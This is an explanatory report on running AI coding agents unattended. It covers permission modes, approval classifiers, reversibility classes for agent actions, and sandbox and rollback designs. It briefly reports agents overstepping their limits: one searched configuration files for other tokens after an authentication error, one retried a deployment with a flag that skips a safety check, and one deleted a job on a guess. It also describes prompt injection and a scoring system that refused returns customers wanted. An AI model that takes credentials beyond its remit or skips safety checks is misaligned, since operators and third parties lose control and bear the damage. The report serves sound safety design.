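# Running AI Coding Agents Without Supervision: Reversibility, Testing and Risk to Third Parties

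## What it means to run a coding agent unattended

A coding agent is a language model in a loop that reads and edits code, runs commands and calls other software to finish a task. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent all work this way. A coding agent runs unattended when no person reviews its actions before they take effect. A programmer who reads the log the next morning has still run the agent unattended, because the commands have already run. Running unattended lets an agent work for hours without someone approving each step, but it also means nobody is there to stop a bad command.

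### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice when they press the payment button twice, and a programmer types one sentence asking an agent to fix this. The shop keeps its code in a repository, a folder containing the files and the history of every saved change. The agent software combines the programmer's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools into a single text, the prompt, and sends it to the model.

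*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a user's request. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, which is a single action by the software, such as a file edit, a shell command or a web request. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the files on the machine have already changed by the time the final message appears.

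A model accepts only a limited amount of text, so when the prompt grows close to that limit, the software replaces the conversation with a shorter version. If a user of Claude Code writes "don't push", the software blocks pushes, but Anthropic warns that this restriction can disappear if the shortening removes the user's message.

To fix the payment bug, the agent first uses read-only tool calls to search for the payment code and open the relevant files. It then edits two of them, runs the program, and runs the tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. If a test fails, the error goes into the prompt and the model can try another edit.

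Once the tests pass, the agent makes a commit, a saved state of the files with a note on what changed. It puts the commit on a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't change the main version. It then pushes the branch, or copies it to the shared repository on a host such as GitHub, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. A continuous integration (CI) service builds the program and runs the tests again on its own machines. After the merge, many teams deploy first to staging, a trial copy of the system, and then to production, the live system that holds the customers' data.

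Pushing code, opening a pull request and deploying each require a credential, which is a key or token that lets its holder act on a system. A scoped credential allows only specific actions on specific resources, such as pushing to one repository. The credentials an agent can access limit the damage it can do, whatever its task. An agent doesn't need the production database password to fix the payment button, but it can use that password if it finds it in a configuration file.

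### From approving every action to approving none

A permission mode is a setting that determines which tool calls run immediately, which must first pass an automated check, and which need a person's approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's six modes.

| Mode | What runs without asking a person | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads | Claude Code asks a person |
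| acceptEdits | Reads, file edits and common file commands in the working folder | Claude Code asks a person |
| plan | Reads, and exploratory commands that a classifier allows | Edits wait until a person approves the plan |
| auto | Reads, most edits in the working folder, and whatever else a classifier allows | Claude Code blocks them and returns the reason to the model |
| dontAsk | Reads and tools on a list written in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
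| bypassPermissions | Almost everything | Claude Code still asks about, or refuses, a few actions such as deleting the home folder |

How much an agent can do is separate from whether a person watches it. An agent in dontAsk mode needs nobody at the keyboard, yet it may be able to do less than an agent in acceptEdits mode. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a separate Codex setting for each. The sandbox mode determines what the agent's commands can technically touch, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach. If an operator chooses a read-only sandbox and a policy of never asking, the agent works alone but can't change any files. One flag, which OpenAI advises against, removes both the sandbox and the approvals.

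In auto mode, a model called an approval classifier, rather than a person, allows or blocks tool calls, so this counts as unattended operation under the definition above. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code in auto mode unless an organisation or user has chosen otherwise. A programmer who installs it and changes nothing therefore runs most actions unattended. Anthropic does not claim that auto mode guarantees safety, and it advises against using the mode in place of review on sensitive operations. The company LangChain describes the Auto mode of its Deep Agents Code as "not sandbox containment".

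### How agents come to run alone

Some people gradually come to run an agent unattended without deciding to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of manual permission prompts, and people who click "approve" that often stop reading closely. Many of them add standing rules that let, for instance, every Python command run without a prompt. Such a rule allows nearly anything, because a Python script can do whatever the agent writes into it. Claude Code suspends these broad rules when a session enters auto mode.

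Others plan to leave the agent unattended, handing over a long task in the evening or starting the agent from a script. For a fully unattended run, Anthropic suggests bypassPermissions mode inside a container or virtual machine, which separates the agent from the rest of the computer. Since nobody is there to answer prompts, the software needs a fixed rule for actions that would otherwise wait for approval, and vendors have chosen different rules. When a script starts a current version of Claude Code, it uses Manual mode and refuses any call that needs approval unless the operator has arranged for it in advance. If the operator selects auto mode for the script and the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total, the agent continues without the blocked actions. Anthropic's earlier engineering post described a stricter rule, under which Claude Code ended the process at that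 point. LangChain ignores its Auto and YOLO settings in scripted runs and limits shell access to a list of allowed commands.

Scheduled jobs also start without a person. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) announced runs on the company's own servers that begin hourly, nightly or weekly, on a call from another program, or on an event in a repository. For example, a monitoring system can start a run when errors rise; the agent reads the error report, compares it with recent commits and opens a draft pull request before an engineer has looked at the alert. Anthropic starts these runs in auto mode where that mode is available. The operator chooses which repositories, network access and connectors (links to services such as Slack) a run can use, but the default includes every connector the user has. The label "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without a reported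 failure, not that the agent finished the task.

When events trigger the agent, someone other than the operator may start a run. On a public repository, a stranger can do so by opening a pull request, and the agent then reads what the stranger wrote.

### Reviewing each action and reviewing the finished change

An agent can run all night without approval and still merge nothing until a person has read the result. GitHub designed Copilot cloud agent to work this way. The agent works in a temporary environment where, according to GitHub, it can run tests before it pushes. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* states that its pull requests always open as drafts. Where a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who requested the work does not count, so a second person must read the change. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*,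 CI jobs do not start by default until someone clicks a button, because they can have access to secrets and the agent may have edited the files that define them.

Administrators can relax both controls. They can let the CI jobs run without the click, and since September 2026 they can let a model's approval count towards the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The second option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain file paths. If they turn it on in a repository that requires one approval, a change can meet that requirement without a person reading it.

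Reviewing the finished change can also miss some of what the agent did, and no setting fixes this. The reviewer sees the lines of code that the agent proposes to alter. If the agent deleted a database table or posted a token to a website while it worked, those lines won't show it. Pull request review works well when pull requests are the agent's only way to affect the outside world, but it is a poor checkpoint for an agent with a shell, a network connection and many credentials.

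An agent may also be able to bypass the pull request by pushing directly to the repository's main branch. Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. But Anthropic now lists pushes to the main branch among the actions the classifier allows by default, whereas the earlier engineering post listed them among those it blocks. The remaining safeguard is branch protection, a rule on the host that rejects direct pushes. Whether it stops the agent depends on whose credential the agent holds. In scheduled runs on Anthropic's servers, a rule that the user's own account can bypass does not stop the agent.

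### The parties

An unattended run involves several parties. The model developer trains the language model. The tool vendor writes the software that runs the loop and offers the permission modes. An infrastructure provider hosts the repositories, servers or databases on which the agent acts. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and gives it access, and the individual engineer types the request or saves the schedule. A third party is anyone outside the operator who did not agree to the run but whom the agent's actions can affect, such as the shop's customers.

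One party can fill several of these roles. Anthropic is both the model developer and the tool vendor for Claude Code, and it is also part of the infrastructure when Claude Code runs on its servers. A freelancer is both operator and engineer, while in a large company the two can have quite different powers. OpenAI (2026) reports that when it runs Codex internally, administrators confine the agent to a sandbox, block some network destinations, and set requirements that users cannot override, so an engineer there cannot choose to run the agent without a sandbox.

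Responsibility does not always follow this division of power. Anthropic notes that anything a scheduled task does through a user's GitHub or Slack account appears under that user's name. The first time an interactive session is opened with bypassPermissions enabled, Claude Code prompts whoever is at the keyboard to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks.

### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

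Anthropic distinguishes four causes in its engineering post. The first is overeager behaviour, where the agent works towards the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve of. In one case from the company's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began to search configuration files for other tokens that might work. In another, a safety check stopped a deployment and the agent retried with a flag that skips the check.

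An honest mistake is an error about what an action will affect, such as treating a shared database as a test copy or someone else's branch as the agent's own. Such mistakes are not sharply distinct from overeagerness. When one user asked an agent to "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent was guessing at the target, and it was also attempting something the user had not clearly authorised.

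In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a file, a web page or the output of a tool, and these divert the agent from its user's task when it reads them. The fourth cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, but that statement applies to the models it had at the time.

The incident log records the kinds of failure that occurred among one company's staff, but without a count of all the runs, we can't tell how often they occur. Anthropic points out that blocking the action works in all four cases. Other remedies are narrower. A clearer request, for example, may prevent a mistaken deletion, but it will do much less against an attacker, who can keep rewriting the hidden text until some version gets through.

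Whether the shop's programmer can go home while the agent fixes the payment button depends on four questions:

1. What can the agent reach? A token for one repository exposes much less than the password to the payment database.
2. Can anyone check its work? A test that presses the button twice would catch this bug, if somebody has written one, but it would not reveal a stray command that the agent ran along the way.
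3. Can the operator undo the effects? Restoring an edited file is easy, and the shop can refund a double charge, but it cannot recall customer data that has reached a public website.
4. Who bears the loss? A double charge falls first on customers who never agreed to the run, and the shop, the engineer and the vendors may each hold that another of them should pay.

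## Theory: what makes an action reversible

Running an agent without supervision is less risky when the operator can undo more of its mistakes. But "undo" can mean restoring a file exactly as it was or refunding a customer who has gone without the money for a few days. Researchers in automated planning, databases and AI agents have proposed more exact definitions, but they don't all agree on one.

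### From a yes-or-no test to a recovery cost

In automated planning, the branch of computer science that works out sequences of actions to reach a goal, a state is a list of facts about the world, and an action changes some of those facts. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action reversible if there is a way to undo all its effects. They call it uniformly reversible if the same sequence of actions undoes it whatever the state was beforehand. Formally, let S be a set of states and a[s] the state that results from taking action a in state s. Then a is uniformly S-reversible if there is one sequence of actions π such that, for every s in S where a is possible, the agent can carry out π from a[s] and return to s.

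Suppose the shop has a setting for express payment, and the agent sets it to on. Undoing this means setting it back to off if it was off before, and doing nothing if it was already on. No single sequence of steps works in both cases, so whoever reverses the action has to know what the setting was before.

Classifying actions only as reversible or irreversible leaves out whether recovery is certain to work and how much it costs. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) addresses both for actions with more than one possible outcome. An action is weakly reversible if, after each possible outcome, some sequence of events leads back to the earlier state. It is strongly reversible if the agent has a plan that always gets back eventually, assuming that an action repeated forever produces each of its possible outcomes infinitely often. The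 paper also gives every action a cost and defines two budgets. For each outcome, the weak budget takes the cost of the lowest-cost successful way back, and the strong budget takes the cost of the highest-cost way back that the plan allows. Each budget is then set to its highest figure across all outcomes.

The paper's example is a shopping agent for which every action costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart can fail if the item becomes unavailable, but the agent can get back from either outcome with a single action, so the weak and strong budgets are both 1. Placing an order is harder to reverse. If the item hasn't shipped, the agent can cancel the order, search again and put the item back in the cart, at a total cost of 3. If it has shipped, the agent must return it before searching again and putting it back in the cart, which brings the total to 12.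 The weak budget is 12, but the strong budget has no limit because each attempt to put the item back in the cart can fail and send the agent back to searching.

Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent may act alone when the strong budget is small and should otherwise ask a person. A small weak budget isn't enough, because it shows only that recovery within that budget is possible. The rule is cautious because the model contains no probabilities. A recovery that nearly always works on the second attempt has the same unlimited strong budget as one that usually fails for weeks.

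All of these definitions depend on which facts the state includes. If the state omits what customers have read, an agent can send them a message, delete it and restore the state perfectly, even if they have already read it.

### Three requirements and five classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out what exact restoration requires in practice:

1. A version history or a copy made beforehand must hold the whole prior state.
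2. The actor must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of every product's old price meets the first requirement. But the log doesn't help if the agent can't write to the price table, and it can't cancel purchases customers have already made at the new price.

From these requirements, Waghmare and Sufi build five classes, each with a suggested rule for what the agent may do alone.

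| Class | What it covers | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an equivalent state that the actor accepts, at a bounded and knowable cost | Ask, or spend from a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; this includes changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask every time |
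| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, destruction without a copy, or anything else that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

A tool call takes the class of its worst effect, and any call the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4. An operator can lower a call to R1 by arranging a backup. The operator declares what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep the copy, and the software must confirm the copy before the call runs. If the copy fails, the original class applies. No backup can lower the class of a disclosure. The classifier checks only the declaration, so the operator must build the backup and make sure it works.

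Waghmare and Sufi also published a registry with draft labels for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. The registry labels 333 tools R0. Of the other 203, which change something, it labels 115 irreversible, 39 hard to recover, 18 compensable and 31 restorable. These figures count tools, so they don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

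MCP has its own labels, which a tool's maker can use to mark it as read-only or destructive, for example. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and 118 tools got a different class from the one in the registry. No MCP label marks an action as compensable. If an operator required approval for R2 and above, relying on the MCP labels would mean that 20 tools ran without the approval they need under the registry, while 41 others were held for approval unnecessarily by the registry's classes.

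### Compensation, from databases to agents

The idea of compensation comes from databases, where a transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. A long transaction can hold up many short ones. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that other users' work can run in between. Each smaller transaction has a compensating transaction that semantically undoes it, as cancelling a seat undoes booking it. If the saga fails partway, the database runs the compensating transactions for the finished steps in reverse order.

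By then, other people may have used the results of the finished steps. To preserve that later work, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, require compensation to leave the database consistent but not to restore its old state. The result may differ from what would have happened without the original transaction. Suppose an agent cuts a price by mistake and a customer buys at that price. Compensation corrects the price and lets the order stand, whereas restoring yesterday's copy of the database would erase the order.

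Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply sagas to groups of language-model agents. Their system pairs every operation with a compensating one and saves the details needed for compensation, such as booking numbers and cancellation deadlines. It also records which operations depend on which. For a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, the agents book the outward flight, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the return flight. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the outward flight in that order, and replans the affected part of the trip.

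Chang and Geng describe compensation as a return to the original state, but their example for a flight is to cancel it "with applicable fees", which leaves the traveller with less money than before booking. Their experiments used planning problems, such as getting a family home for Thanksgiving dinner, in which undoing a step means changing a schedule. The experiments therefore give little evidence about whether an agent can cancel real bookings, or what that would cost.

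*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people check an agent's actions after they happen, because results are often easier to judge than code. This is safe only if the person can undo a bad result or has limited in advance how bad it can be. The paper's software, also called GoEX, runs agents' actions and offers two kinds of undo. With reversal, a language model writes an inverse command for each action, and for files and databases the software can first try both commands on a copy. With versioning, the software stores versions of files in Git, or keeps a database transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the result. Unlike reversal, versioning can guarantee that an action can be undone, but it is slower, and other users may have to wait for the open transaction to finish.

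What GoEX can undo depends on the access it has. With full access to a database, it can roll back a change. In a Gmail account it has fewer options, although it can save a copy of an email before deleting it. Nobody can recall an email that went out some time ago. For actions that can't be undone, Patil and colleagues rely on damage confinement, which means limiting beforehand what the agent can affect. A user might let the agent read email but not send it, or give it credentials for Slack but not for the bank.

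GoEX counts deleting a Slack message as undoing it. Waghmare and Sufi classify a message meant for outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete it, because the recipients may already have read it. Their rule is safer for an unattended run, because a message may stay up all night before anyone thinks of deleting it.

### Scoring an action before it runs

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give each proposed action a score for how well the agent could reverse it, and refuse the action if the score is too low. A person first writes down, for every tool that changes something, what could reverse it. The score of a single step then depends on the kind of reversal:

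- If the step has an exact inverse, it scores w, the writer's confidence in that claim, which is at most 1.
- If the inverse works only under some condition, the step scores w when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't.
- If the agent can only compensate for the step, it scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- If the step uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system, it scores 0.

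POLAR gives a sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step and blocks anything below 0.80. At a confidence of 0.9, an action with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81 and goes ahead, but one with a loss of 0.2 scores 0.72 and is blocked. Ten steps with the same small loss therefore score the same as one, whereas the budgets of Canonaco and colleagues add up such losses.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and business. The gains were largest for weaker models on airline tasks. In retail, POLAR often refused returns and exchanges, which customers may well have asked for.

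It isn't clear that judging reversibility produced the gains. In a further test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues left POLAR with only the exact inverses. The airline rules contain none, so this version refused nearly every change, yet it gained about as much as the full version (0.087 against 0.080). Refusing more often may have helped the weaker models regardless of the reason for refusing. The task score doesn't measure harm, so the results don't show how much damage POLAR prevented.

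### The agent's context and the state of the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into two parts. The epistemic state is the agent's context, meaning the conversation, the results of its tool calls and what it has concluded so far. Software can always restore an earlier version of the context by deleting the later text. The world state is everything the agent has changed outside its context, and only some of those changes can be undone. If an operator rewinds the context alone, the agent may lose the record that it has emailed the customers and email them again.

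Zhai and colleagues sort actions by their effect on the world state. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable. Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost.

If a user changes the request halfway through a run, the agent must compensate for every compensable action that conflicts with the new request. If an irreversible action conflicts with it, the agent can't fully meet the new request. This follows from the definitions, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that a better model can't avoid either consequence once it has acted. A better model could still avoid taking the action in the first place. Zhai and colleagues recommend changing the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel, or reordering the work so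 that irreversible steps come last.

They also define a reversibility ratio for a task T:

ρ(T) = (number of idempotent and reversible tools available for T) ÷ (number of all tools available for T)

An agent with three tools for reading, one for editing files and one for sending email has a ratio ρ of 0.8 if its file edits are reversible. According to Zhai and colleagues, a run of n actions contains on average at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with an unavoidable cost. This holds only if the agent uses its compensable and irreversible tools at least as often as their share of its tools would suggest. An agent with a ratio of 0.8 might send no emails overnight, or it might send a thousand. Adding five more reading tools would raise its ratio to 0.9 without making the email tool safer. The ratio can help compare two sets of tools for the same job, but it is a poor guide to whether an agent can safely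 run alone.

### Five actions in one run

Suppose the agent fixing the shop's double charge edits a file, commits the change and pushes it to a shared branch. It then drops a column from the orders database because the column looks unused, and emails the affected customers. Under Waghmare and Sufi's criteria, these actions fall into the following classes.

| Action | Class with good preparation | What changes the class |
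|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | R1, if Git or a backup holds the previous version | R4 if the edit overwrites work that nobody has saved elsewhere |
| Commit | R1, if a reset can move the branch back and keep the files | No longer R1 by this route during a merge, because the reset loses Git's record of the merge |
| Push to the shared branch | R1, if nobody has fetched the commit and the agent may put the branch back | R2 once colleagues have built on it; R3 if only an administrator can put the branch back; R4 if it exposes a secret to outsiders |
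| Drop a database column | R1, if the agent has a fresh copy and the right to write it back, and nobody has been affected | R2 if the shop can rebuild missing values at a known cost; R3 if only an administrator can restore the backup; R4 if there is no copy |
| Email customers | R4 | Neither a backup nor more authority changes it |

Whether dropping the database column is reversible depends on all three requirements. Suppose the last backup ran at midnight and the agent drops the column at 3 a.m., so the backup lacks three hours of values. If the payment company holds those values, the shop can copy them back at a cost it can estimate, which makes the action compensable. If the agent's credential doesn't allow it to restore a backup, someone has to get up and do it, and the action is hard to recover. Even with a perfect copy and full authority, the action can fail the third requirement. If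 the checkout doesn't work without the column, the shop loses the orders of everyone who tries to buy before morning, and restoring the column doesn't recover them.

Whether the agent can undo the push depends mostly on what colleagues have done since. If nobody has fetched the commit, the agent can restore the branch to its earlier state. Once a colleague has built on the commit, removing it could destroy their work. The usual remedy is compensation, in which a second commit reverses the first and both stay in the history. Waghmare and Sufi found a similar problem with single files in their experiments, where restoring a whole file from a saved copy erased edits that someone else had made since.

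An action can therefore move to a worse class after the agent takes it. At 3 a.m. the push is restorable, but by 10 a.m. three colleagues may have built on it. If someone is watching the run, they might notice the mistake within a minute, while every action is still in its best class. An operator who first reads the log in the morning should plan for the class each action will be in by then.

Researchers disagree about whether a sent email is reversible. Zhai and colleagues list it as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Patil and colleagues treat it as impossible to undo once some time has passed, and Waghmare and Sufi consider it irreversible as soon as it reaches someone outside. The email's content seems to matter more than these labels. A correction can fix a wrong refund date, but it does nothing for an email that reveals one customer's address to another.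 A label attached to the email tool applies equally to both emails, which is a reason to use the stricter class when nobody will read the message before it goes out.

Under the suggested policy, the agent could edit and commit on its own. It could also push if the branch can still be restored to its earlier state, but it could drop the column only if someone had already made a copy and the other requirements were met. The email would have to wait for a person. The agent could save it as a draft, which the operator can still delete, and continue the rest of the work overnight.

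### Reversibility and severity

An action can be compensable and still do serious harm. Suppose the agent's fix is wrong and the shop charges 5,000 customers an extra £60 each. The shop can refund all £300,000 at a cost it knows in advance, so the charge looks compensable. But some customers may miss a rent payment before the refund arrives, and the refund doesn't undo that. The longer the overcharge goes unnoticed, the more customers miss their rent.

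The definition of R2 makes this problem easy to overlook because it requires an equivalent state that the actor accepts, and here the actor is the shop or an agent working for it. The customers never agreed that a refund three days later was good enough. The budgets of Canonaco and colleagues have a similar gap, because they include the cost of the recovery actions but not what people suffer in the meantime.

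Counting the missed rent as an effect of the action would put the double charge in R3 or R4, under the rule that the worst effect decides the class. But almost any action that affects people has some consequence that nobody can undo, if only lost time, so counting such consequences would put most of these actions in R4, and the classes would no longer separate them.

An action can also be irreversible but nearly harmless, such as replying to one customer's question about opening hours. A strict rule against irreversible actions would needlessly stop an agent from sending that reply.

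Waghmare and Sufi don't offer their classes as a substitute for judging severity or checking authorisation. An operator needs to ask separately how much harm an action could do before anyone reverses it, and who would be harmed. For the double charge, limiting how many customers the agent may charge in one night would reduce that harm without changing the action's class.

Classifying each action separately can also miss harm that builds up over several actions. Reading a file of customer data is R0 because it changes nothing, but it puts the data in the agent's context, and a later web request could send it out. Once a session has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software assigns R4 to any call that could send data out, unless the operator has approved every destination.

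### The dispute over labels

Waghmare and Sufi tested the registry on 150 of its tools, with Sufi as the only reviewer. For 139 of the tools, he approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. He rated 148 tools and left two unrated for lack of information. His ratings matched the registry's in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in six.

This does not mean the registry is right half the time. The reviewer was a co-author who saw the AI system's suggestions first, and AI had also helped draft the registry, so neither set of labels can be treated as correct. At least one AI suggestion was wrong, because it overlooked an option that lets a search tool write to a file. The sample also included every tool labelled R1 or R2, which are a small part of the registry but were the most disputed.

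Agreement varied widely by label. The reviewer kept 28 of the 34 R0 labels he checked and 30 of the 34 R4 labels. Of the 31 tools that the registry called restorable, he agreed on one. He rated 15 of the others compensable, ten hard to recover and five irreversible. According to Waghmare and Sufi, the differences came partly from assumptions about who might see a change, who could carry out the recovery and whether to allow for failures. A reviewer can't determine these from a tool's name. For example, he can't tell from the word "push" whether a colleague has already fetched the commit.

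A wrong label matters most when it is R1, because that label lets the agent change things without asking. Before relying on an R1 label, an operator can test it by running the tool on a copy of the system, undoing the change with the agent's own credential and comparing the result with the original.

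## Experiments with sandboxes, snapshots and rollback

An unattended run usually needs both containment, which limits what an agent can reach, and rollback, which restores what it has changed. A sandbox must give the agent access to its own project, so the agent can still damage that project. Rollback cannot recall data that has already left the machine.

### Containing the agent, layer by layer

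Suppose the shop's programmer wants to leave the agent working on the payment bug overnight. She can start with file limits, which stop the agent's commands from writing outside the project folder or reading folders that hold keys. But Docker's *Run your coding agent in a sandbox* warns that its sandbox shares the project folder with the agent, which can change or delete anything in it, and recommends version control. The agent could also add a harmful command to the build script, and that command would run outside the sandbox the next time the programmer builds the project.

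A sandbox with a network allow-list blocks the agent from contacting any destination not on the list. Docker's "Balanced" policy, for example, allows common development services and blocks everything else by default. The agent can then download a package but can't post customer data to an unknown website. It may still be able to post the data to a permitted site, because sites that host code for download usually accept uploads too. A rule that allows the whole site allows access to a stranger's public repository as well as the shop's private one.

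The operator also chooses between a container and a virtual machine. A container shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system that enforces permissions, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes control of that kernel must still break through the software that runs the virtual machine. Yan (2025) points out in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* that a full virtual machine often takes tens of seconds to start. That is too slow to start a fresh one for every command, but it matters little for an overnight run that needs only one start.

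Containers and virtual machines do not limit what an agent does through connections the operator has left open. For example, an agent inside a virtual machine can delete orders from the production database if it has the password and a network route to the database.

Operators can address this problem directly by limiting the agent's credentials, for example by giving it the password for a test database instead. Docker keeps API keys on the host computer and supplies them through a proxy, a program that relays the sandbox's network requests. If a proxy adds the key to each request, the agent can't copy the key but can use it throughout the run. Operators are also limited to the permission scopes a service offers. If a hosting company's only token can both create and delete servers, the operator can't grant one permission without the other.

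Backups are the last layer of protection, but they don't include changes made since the last copy. They belong in a separate account whose credentials never enter the sandbox, because an agent that can delete the database may be able to use the same credential to delete a backup.

In the *ANI-Gamut* (2026) pilot, an agent configured routers that several customers shared, using interfaces that ranged from raw commands to high-level requests. The higher-level interface made the agent more reliable but didn't change how often it damaged other customers' networks. *ANI-Gamut* attributes this to isolation by the routers, which kept each customer's traffic separate whatever the agent did. But the pilot used one model and at most 20 runs per condition, and the agent tended to abandon a task when something went wrong, so the results are weak evidence of how well the isolation would hold against an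 agent that kept trying.

### Saving earlier states of the files

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes two undo mechanisms in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. The simpler one is an operation log. Each time OpenDev creates, changes or deletes a file, it records the operation and the file's previous contents. An undo command reverses the latest operation, for instance by restoring the old text.

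The undo log keeps only the last 50 operations. According to Bui, users rarely need to go back more than a dozen or so. That may be true of someone at the keyboard, but an agent can make far more than 50 changes overnight. The log also records only edits the agent makes through its file tools. If the agent installs a package from the command line and the installer rewrites a project file, the log won't include that change.

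OpenDev therefore also keeps a shadow Git repository that shares no history with the project's own. At every step that changes files, OpenDev stores the state of the project folder there. To undo a step, it compares the current files with the stored ones and restores those that differ, including any the installer changed.

The shadow repository skips any file that the project's Git settings exclude. Programmers usually exclude build output, which they can regenerate, but many also exclude local password files and small test databases, which may exist nowhere else. The snapshots sit in the user's home folder, so an agent with that user's permissions and no limits on file access could delete them along with the project.

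Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025), in *NaSh*, propose saving changes at the level of the file system, which captures a command's edits wherever they occur. They start from the overlay file system, a technique that containers already use. A command can read the real files, but everything it writes goes into a separate layer on top of them. If the user accepts the result, the software copies the layer into the real files; otherwise it deletes the layer.

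With an ordinary overlay, other programs don't see a command's changes until the user accepts them, and after that the user can't undo them. Layers also pile up, and each file access may have to search all of them. NaSh would instead use an inverse overlay, in which the command changes the real files immediately and the software saves the old versions in a layer. The user could then work with the new files for days and still undo the command, until the disk filled up and the software discarded the oldest layers.

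For an unattended run on a live system, the ordinary overlay seems safer. If the agent edits the shop's payment code at 3 a.m., the ordinary overlay keeps the new version away from customers until someone accepts it. With an inverse overlay, the programmer can undo the edit in the morning, but customers will have used the new version for hours.

NaSh would also let the user undo one command and keep later ones, which can cause conflicts. It could compare version numbers to detect when two commands changed the same file. Other conflicts are harder to find. For example, if one command installs a package and a later command installs another package that depends on it, undoing only the first command leaves the second package without its dependency.

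To control effects outside the file system, NaSh would block a command's network access unless the user allows it, and the user could only allow all outside calls or none. Gyawali and colleagues suggest that services could one day offer an undo routine with each call and state its conditions, such as a deadline. Some services might cancel an order for a server but keep the payment. NaSh is a design proposal, and the paper reports no measurements.

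### Keeping changes only if a check passes

In an unattended run, nobody is there to undo mistakes, so the software needs a rule for when to roll back. Yan's prototype uses the exit code, a number that a command returns to show whether it succeeded. The prototype immediately runs commands listed as read-only and blocks those listed as destructive, such as wiping the disk. Before running any other command that changes files, it copies the project folder. If the exit code signals a failure, it restores the copy. Otherwise, it discards the copy.

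Yan tested this on a 250 MB Python project with a very small language model. The test had ten scenarios and 80 attempts, 20 each for read-only commands, destructive commands on the prototype's blocklist, commands that failed, and valid changes. The prototype did what Yan intended in all 80. This shows that the mechanism works, but the test didn't cover dangerous commands missing from the blocklist.

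The exit code is also a weak test of whether a change was good. A script that deletes the wrong files but finishes normally returns a success code, so the prototype keeps the deletion and discards the only remaining copy of those files.

Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per transaction, but the percentage doesn't match the paper's timings. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, which is 39% longer. The 1.8 seconds is more useful than the percentage because most of that time is spent copying the folder, so it depends on the size of the project. Three hundred such commands would add about nine minutes to a night's work, which most operators could accept.

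Yan acknowledges that copying files doesn't help with cloud services that hold their own state. If the agent rents a server and a later step fails, restoring the project folder leaves the server running and adding charges. The software would have to send the cloud company a request to shut the server down. Yan leaves this feature to future versions of the prototype, which would need a compensating action for every outside call they allow.

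Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use a stronger check in a system that repairs faults in cloud services. One agent detects the fault, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and an undo agent reverses repairs that fail. Only the repair and undo agents may change anything, and never at the same time. The check is a severity score for the state s of the service:

μ(s) = w₁ × (active alerts) + w₂ × (broken service agreements) + w₃ × (unhealthy machines)

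The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. STRATUS records the state before a repair and then runs up to 20 commands. It keeps the changes unless the score has risen, in which case the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. STRATUS blocks commands that it can't undo or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

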